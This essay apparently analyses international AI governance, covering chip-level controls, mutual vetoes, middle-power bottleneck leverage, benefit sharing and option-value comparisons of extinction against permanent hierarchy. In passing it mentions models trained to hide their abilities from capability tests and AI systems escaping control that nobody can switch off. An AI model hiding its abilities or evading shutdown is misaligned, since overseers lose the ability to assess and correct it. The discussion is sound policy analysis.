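Written rules depend on governments choosing to follow them. Scher and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which American and Chinese officials could each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Aarne and Petrie examine how hardware might enable such arrangements. In their design, each AI chip sits in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which checks what the chip is about to do and can block it. The rules this processor enforces can change only if an agreed group of governments signs the update with cryptographic keys.

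The simplest use is to cap the size of models or the computation used to train them, and the second processor could check such a cap fairly easily. But methods would keep improving under the cap, and a leader with more chips could run more AI researchers to improve them. Capping what models can do would be a better safeguard, but it would require tests that a developer could not cheat, for example by training a model to hide its abilities. Those tests would be very hard to build.

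Leaders could also share their models. A leader could give a follower an encrypted copy that ran privately on the follower's own chips and that the leader could not recall. The follower could use the model but not extract its weights. In principle, the leader's chips could block a new model from running until the follower had its copy, but Aarne and Petrie think this would probably need a trusted third party to hold the model in the meantime.

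With a mutual veto, chips would need an operating licence that every participating bloc had to renew. A bloc that refused could disable much of the others' computing power. Aarne and Petrie don't expect governments to use the veto regularly. It is meant to give blocs that have fallen behind a way to make the leaders slow down or share technology, with less risk of war than threatening sabotage.

The last possibility is to concentrate all frontier development in one shared project and use the hardware to check that nobody trains frontier models elsewhere. This would need less new technology than the other options but more political trust. The country that hosted the project's computers could seize them unless the partners spread them across several countries or could switch them off.

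### Who could defeat the chip guarantees

The state where the chips are designed or made has the best opportunity to cheat, because it could hide a weakness in them. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. To guard against this, each bloc could build the enclosures that protect the other's chips. States outside both blocs would then have to trust the two not to collude.

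Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored chips, but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. Those odds might be enough to prevent large-scale secret training, but a thief who wanted to extract a model might need to compromise only one chip.

A mutual veto has a more awkward weakness. A leader that secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could refuse to renew everyone else's licences and be the only state with working frontier hardware. Letting a majority renew the licences would prevent this, but it would also remove any single follower's veto. Aarne and Petrie expect the power to approve new rules to go to a few major states or blocs, with smaller states perhaps sharing one signature, so Kenya would be very unlikely to get its own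 veto.

A leader that controlled chip production could also escape openly by making new chips without the second processor. Other states would have some time to respond, but perhaps not much. If the world's stock of AI chips were doubling every year, the leader would need about a year to make as many unrestricted chips as there were restricted ones. No leader could do this alone if the supply chain were spread across several blocs that each needed the others to make advanced chips.

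Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two equal blocs would keep an agreement of this kind. Neither gains by cheating if

U × (1 − P) × W < 1.

U is the value of winning the AI race, on a scale where keeping the present balance is worth 1. P is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and W is the chance that the first side to cheat wins. If U is 1.5 and P is 10%, the agreement is stable when W is below 74%. A W that low seems plausible if the other side detects cheating quickly.

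A leader that was already much stronger might have a 90% chance of winning. By the same formula, it would keep the agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 26%. All these values are guesses, but they suggest that the further ahead the leader was, the more the agreement would depend on its fear that a race would end in catastrophe.

The chip controls are not ready either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could resist a capable government secretly trying to break them, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. Chips already in use would need new parts or have to be replaced. If followers have only a few years to bargain, work on the controls would have to start before there was a treaty.

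### Holding something the leader needs

Leicht's preferred strategy, set out in *a roadmap for ai middle powers*, needs no treaty. It is for countries outside the United States and China to build their policy around bottlenecks, the sectors that stand between AI progress and its effects on the real world. Some of these are inputs to AI itself, such as Dutch lithography (chip-printing) machines and South Korean memory. Others matter once the AI exists. If a model designs a cancer drug, someone still has to run the trials and manufacture it. If it designs robots, someone has to build each version and report what went wrong, and Leicht thinks a factory that can do this may be almost as hard to build as the model.

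The strategy is attractive mainly because the leverage might grow as the leader advances. If AI makes design cheap and abundant, factories and testing will be the scarce resources, so their owners can ask for more. Leicht also thinks a coalition could use its control of lithography machines and memory to get the chips for its own frontier project. He estimates that the project would need 3 million chips of Nvidia's recent Blackwell class.

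But a leader has a strong incentive to replace such inputs, and ORF Middle East cites China's experience as evidence that sustained investment can get around the lithography bottleneck. A leader could also buy the assets. Leicht worries that owners may sell their factories to American investors before understanding what they will be worth, and that the United States will rebuild industries at home if foreign plants are too outdated to work closely with AI. Chatham House recommends that governments review foreign investment and block takeovers of strategic AI assets.

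How long the leverage lasts depends on how long a replacement takes. If human engineers would need ten years to replace a machine, and AI made the work five times as fast, the leverage would last two years. Factories still take time to build and test, so the real speed-up would probably be smaller. Even so, AI would shorten the leverage, which makes a scarce input more useful for winning something permanent early than for defending a position indefinitely.

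A government does not necessarily control a vital company just because it hosts the company's headquarters or operations. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between where a firm has its headquarters and where it does the work. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four.

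The Netherlands hosts ASML's headquarters and main factory, but it still has to take American policy into account. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that in June the Dutch trade minister joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains. The same week, the Dutch government was lobbying against a bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China.

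guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, considers each bottleneck fragile on its own but thinks a coalition could pool them, combining ASML with South Korean memory, Japanese chip-making equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, and German industrial data. Such a coalition would be hard to hold together, because the United States could offer any member a better deal for leaving. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that tying European industry to American AI companies would deepen Europe's dependence on them. That seems right if the factories come to rely on one company's models, and less so if they can switch between suppliers.

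A treaty could also take this leverage away. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Netherlands could not export a lithography machine without American and Chinese consent. However, Scher and colleagues expect that states with particular leverage over AI development might join the executive council, so the Dutch would do better to ask for a seat on it while they could still refuse to sign.

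### Benefits that a leader could take back

Proposals to share AI's benefits are popular partly because they make states more willing to join treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to attract states by sharing AI resources with them, and notes that trade restrictions on states that stay out could add to the pressure to join. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests AI development funds run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. Such funds could do a lot of good, but only while donors kept paying into them.

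A promise of access can be worth little, as Britain learned with nuclear weapons. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that full nuclear cooperation would continue after the war. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of it. Britain still had the knowledge its scientists had gained in America, and drew on it to test its own bomb in 1952.

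The same difference appears in AI proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a group of states that would jointly buy a world-leading cluster and train a model on it. The project could then offer access to the model over the internet or transfer it to a licensed organisation in each participating state. Whoever controls the central servers can end remote access in minutes, but withdrawing a transferred model would require the holder's cooperation, a hidden off switch or a raid.

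A model copy goes out of date quickly, though. A right to future copies would fix this, but that right would again be only a promise unless the chips enforced it.

Computing power is useful for longer because a follower can run new models on it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres that serve developing countries, financed by development banks and running software that users can move to another supplier. The amount of computing power matters as well as its location. If a follower were given a tenth of the leader's computing power, and the leader's then doubled annually while its own stayed the same, it would have only a 320th of the leader's after five years. A fixed share of each year's chip production would hold its value better, as long as the leader kept delivering the chips.

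A state can host a data centre without controlling it. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) notes that if an American company owns the centre, American law can apply to the data inside. If the chips need a licence to run, a foreign government may be able to switch them off. The hardware that lets followers check on a leader could also be used to shut down the followers' own chips.

Leicht suggests building data centres for American laboratories in return for access to the same models as the American market. The laboratories would then have a reason to lobby Washington on the host's behalf. This is useful protection against favouritism, but it would not have helped during the controls of June 2026, when Americans lost access too. The protection would also weaken if the laboratories no longer needed foreign data centres.

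Shares in the leading companies are the only one of these assets that automatically grows with the leader. A government could buy them without a treaty; Norway's sovereign wealth fund already owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. But the leader's courts and tax authorities would have power over those shares. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. Freezing a peaceful follower's shares would frighten other foreign investors, but that would deter the leader only while it needed their money.

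An excluded state would be safest with a mix of these assets, such as model copies on chips it controls and shares that pay for newer chips. It would still need someone willing to sell it the newer chips.

| Device | What it preserves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Universal cap | Keeps leaders from advancing much further | Freezes existing gaps, and the leaders can agree to exempt themselves |
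| Capability caps in chips | A limit on how far ahead a leader can get | Better methods get round limits on computation, and developers may cheat on tests |
| Mutual veto | Followers' power to demand a slowdown or a share | A leader bypasses its own controls or makes unrestricted chips |
| Shared project | Joint control of the newest models | The host seizes it, or a member builds a secret rival |
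| Scarce inputs | Something to trade for access | The leader buys, copies or replaces them |
| Development funds and remote access | Income and use of current models | The leader stops paying or cuts the connection |
| Computing power on the follower's soil | The ability to run and train models | Chips age, and foreign owners or licences can shut them down |
| Model copies | Use of a model without permission | They go out of date |
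| Ownership shares | Income that grows with the leader | The leader freezes, taxes or confiscates them |

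## Whether irreversibility defeats the case for restriction

Even the best of these devices could fail, so a government that supports a tiered regime has to accept some risk that the hierarchy becomes permanent. Critics can argue that nobody should risk an outcome that can't be undone. But supporters of restriction can make the same argument against an unrestricted race, which could end in extinction or in losing control of the world to AI systems that nobody can switch off.

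Environmental lawyers have debated a similar problem for decades. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage". The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that governments often can't use a rule like this to decide what to do, because every option may cause irreversible harm. Replacing coal with nuclear power, for example, slows climate change but creates other lasting dangers. Irreversibility alone also doesn't make a harm important. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but hardly anyone takes special precautions against it.

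### What an open choice is worth

Irreversibility does matter when people expect to learn more before they have to commit. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave the standard account of why. In Sunstein's summary, they imagined officials deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. If the officials preserve the forest, they can still change their minds later, but they can't bring it back once it has been cleared. Preservation therefore has an extra benefit, called option value, which a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

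Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives the size of this benefit. In a simplified form, if θ is the net gain from going ahead, and waiting reveals what θ is, the option value is

E[max(θ, 0)] − max(E[θ], 0),

where E means the average over all possibilities. This is the average result of deciding after learning θ, minus the result of deciding now. It can't be negative, because a decision-maker who learns more can always ignore the new information.

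Suppose a powerful AI system is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 8. A government that had to decide now would build it, because the average gain is 1. If it could wait for researchers to find out which outcome to expect, it would build the system only if it was safe, for an average gain of 5. The option value of waiting is the difference, 4, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay causes a loss smaller than that.

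However, Fisher stresses that an option has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and is still free to act on it. A tiered regime keeps options open mainly for the leaders, because an excluded state might learn that advanced AI was safe and still be unable to build it. In the example, if the leaders would share a safe system with probability p, waiting is worth 5p to the excluded state, compared with 1 if everyone had gone ahead at once. The excluded state therefore gains from waiting only if p is above 20%.

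Delaying restrictions on AI can also close off choices. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes ways governments could lose the ability to restrain it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model had spread, governments would have to control a huge number of small computing clusters instead of a few large sites.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) shows that irreversible damage is a reason to act early, but irreversible policy costs are a reason to wait. In Pindyck's simplest model, a government should adopt a permanent cut in pollution only once the harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the level that would normally justify it. Greater uncertainty lowers γ, which raises this threshold. If the discount rate is 4% and the harm from a given amount of pollution fluctuates by about 20% a year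 with no trend, γ is 2, so the harm has to be twice the level that would normally justify the cut.

That multiple doesn't apply to AI, because pollution builds up gradually, while one uncontrolled AI system might do all its damage before governments could respond. But the model gives a reason to prefer restrictions that governments can lift, since the higher bar comes from committing to a cost that nobody can recover.

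### An illustrative comparison

Option value can't settle which irreversible harm is worse, but we can use invented numbers to see what the answer depends on. Suppose that without restriction, the chance of extinction is 10% and the chance of a permanent hierarchy is zero. Under a tiered regime, the chance of extinction falls to 4%, but if humanity survives, there is a 20% chance that the hierarchy is permanent. Let a good future be worth 1, extinction 0 and a permanent hierarchy 1 − h, where h is the share of a good future's value that the hierarchy destroys.

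The expected value is 0.9 without restriction and 0.96 × (1 − 0.2h) with it. Restriction is better if

h < 0.06 / 0.192 ≈ 0.31.

In other words, restriction is better unless a permanent hierarchy would destroy more than about 31% of the future's value. That figure is an average over everyone, and some people would lose much more than others. The United States and China have just over a fifth of the world's population. If their citizens lost nothing, everyone else would have to lose about 40% on average to reach the threshold. Permanent subjection might well be that bad, but growing rich more slowly than the leaders probably wouldn't be.

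The threshold also depends on how dangerous AI is, so many disagreements about whether to accept a hierarchy stem from disagreements about that danger. Forecasters in one large tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3% (cited in Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). If a tiered regime reduced that risk in the same proportion, to 1.2%, the threshold would fall to about 9%. But Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that catastrophe is highly likely on the present course. If restriction would cut the chance of extinction from 50% to 20%, it would be worthwhile even if a permanent hierarchy were as bad as extinction.

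Counting extinction as zero is also debatable. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans died out, or that aliens might eventually settle this part of space. If their civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be about 75% less valuable for the very long term than it seems. On that assumption, the threshold falls to about 8%. This calculation leaves out the people who would die, and few governments would reason this way. But MacAskill is right that futures run by humans could differ enormously in value, so avoiding extinction is not enough to make the future good.

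### What an unrestricted race would do

The least realistic number in the comparison is the zero chance of a permanent hierarchy without restriction. Rendall and colleagues note that at most one country could win a race to superintelligence, and that an American monopoly could also help a dictator take power inside the United States. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes power already concentrating in five companies that control the main AI models, and predicts that this will be "nearly impossible to reverse". That prediction seems too strong while Chinese models trail by only months, but the concentration it describes arose without a treaty.

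A panel of 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave a more than 10% chance that the centralisation of power through AI would have catastrophic results within five years, even if governments and companies took pragmatic steps to prevent it. This figure isn't comparable with those above, because the survey's definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, from which the world would recover.

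Let q be the chance that a race leads to a permanent hierarchy, if humanity survives it. Restriction is then better if

h < 0.06 / (0.192 − 0.9q).

| Chance of permanent hierarchy without restriction | Restriction is better if hierarchy destroys less than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31% of the future's value |
| 5% | 41% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 15% | 100% |

If a race has a 15% chance of leading to hierarchy, restriction is better even if hierarchy is as bad as extinction, although the treaty still makes hierarchy more likely than a race does. Critics can fairly blame a tiered regime only for the concentration of power it adds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* applies this standard to its own proposal for an American-led allied project. It accepts that the project would concentrate power further, but describes this as a move from perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps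 one.

Counting projects can understate the change, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not show that anyone will be permanently disempowered, because one must also explain why the means of correction would fail. In a race, those means include rival companies, open-weight models and the freedom to build a competitor. A treaty might remove several of them at once, so concentration could become much harder to undo even if it rose only slightly.

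Restriction might also fail to make AI much safer. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* finds it unclear whether merging Western projects would intensify or ease the race with China. For example, a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but China might put more effort into stealing from it. A tiered regime that included China as a leader would have a better chance of slowing the race than one that excluded it.

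Barnett and Scher rate the risks of bad lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship, and of losing control of AI in four possible futures. They rate the risk of lock-in as high if the United States races to gain control of AI worldwide, and as medium in the other three: a coordinated global halt, light regulation like today's, and a standoff where countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI. They rate the risk of losing control as low under a halt, medium in the standoff, and high in the other two. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, but their ratings suggest that a restriction could make the world safer without making lock-in more likely. A tiered regime would be closer to the American race than to the halt unless the leaders slowed down.

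### Whether a benevolent hierarchy would still be wrong

The comparison so far puts hierarchy and extinction on one scale. Sunstein notes that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean that it differs in kind from losing money and that no payment would replace the species. Some philosophers see the loss of political independence similarly.

Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their life at will. A slave with a kind master may go for years without being beaten or given an unwelcome order, but is still unfree. By the same reasoning, the United States and China would dominate Brazil if they gave it excellent AI systems but could take them away whenever they liked. On this view, h is above zero even if the leaders are generous.

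The winner of an unrestricted race might also dominate other countries, without owing them anything under a treaty. Pettit treats non-domination as a goal to promote rather than a rule that forbids all domination, so someone who shares this view could support a tiered regime that reduced domination overall. They would probably care more about whether excluded states could challenge the leaders' decisions than about how much money those states received.

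Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a treaty under which the United States would hold 52% of the votes in an AGI project founded with eight other countries. Countries outside the project that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive cheap but restricted access, some of the equity, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would be shut out of AI-related trade. Forethought admits that limiting the project to a few founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to keep one country from making all the decisions.

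A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), argues that a democratic coalition captures most of the gain in moral diversity. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases the number by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. Counting this way may be a good measure of the variety of moral views, but it is unlikely to satisfy the people left out. They want a say because the decisions will affect them, whether or not someone in the coalition shares their opinions.

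Supporters of a tiered regime could answer that excluded states would have agreed to it, but signing would be weak evidence that a country accepted its rank if refusing meant losing access to AI. In 1748 David Hume made a similar point about citizens who supposedly consent to their government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The treaty could still be legally valid, because the Vienna Convention voids treaties obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force but has no such rule for economic pressure.

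Most treaties are between unequal states, so dismissing every agreement in which one side had more power would be impractical. Unequal power is a stronger objection when the agreement makes the inequality permanent, because the people who sign can't consent for those born later. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that one generation had no right to bind the next, and calculated from mortality tables that laws should expire after 19 years.

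People who put survival first would reply that leaders can later compensate a population they excluded, but not one that has gone extinct. A benign leader might also decide to share its technology once the danger had passed. This is a good argument for a temporary hierarchy if the danger is large and near, but a much weaker one for a permanent hierarchy, since it relies on a later government choosing to give up power. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also includes permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential, even if people survive.

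### How long it lasts and whom it binds

The length of a restriction affects both risks. Suppose each year of a tiered regime brings a 2% chance that the hierarchy becomes permanent, while safety research reduces the chance of extinction quickly at first and then more slowly:

| Length | Chance of extinction | Chance of permanent hierarchy | Restriction is better if hierarchy destroys less than |
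|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6% | 9.6% | 44% of the future's value |
| 11 years | 4% | 20% | 31% |
| 30 years | 3% | 45% | 16% |

These numbers are also invented, and they assume a race would not itself create a permanent hierarchy. On these numbers, a five-year regime is better than an 11-year one if permanent hierarchy would destroy more than about a fifth of the future's value. A short regime also lets governments use what they learn when deciding whether to renew it. But the table assumes the safety gains last after the restriction ends. Barnett and Scher warn that it could take decades of research before AI development could safely resume. If so, a five-year restriction might only postpone the danger.

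An expiry date protects excluded states only if it comes while they still have bargaining power. The treaty that Forethought drafted is temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. But Forethought argues that after a large intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. If that happened, renegotiating five years later would be far too late. Excluded states would be safer if the treaty expired before anyone built AGI unless those states voted to renew it. This would give them the kind of leverage non-nuclear states gave up in 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

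Whether a restriction also binds the leading states may matter even more than how long it lasts. Most excluded states don't train frontier models, so restricting only them would do little for safety at present, and the most dangerous work would continue in the leading states. If a tiered regime cut the chance of extinction only from 10% to 8%, with the same 20% chance of permanent hierarchy, the threshold would fall to about 11%. A universal cap that cut the chance of extinction to 4% and kept the chance of permanent hierarchy at 5% would be better than no restriction, even if hierarchy were as bad as extinction.

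The leaders are less likely to accept a cap than a tiered regime, so the cap's supporters may have to decide whether to settle for the tiered regime. Suppose they were sure to get a tiered regime with the original 4% and 20% risks if they settled, but risked getting nothing if they held out for the cap. If permanent hierarchy would destroy 30% of the future's value, holding out is worthwhile when the cap has at least a 5% chance of success. If hierarchy would destroy only 10%, the cap would need about a 74% chance of success.
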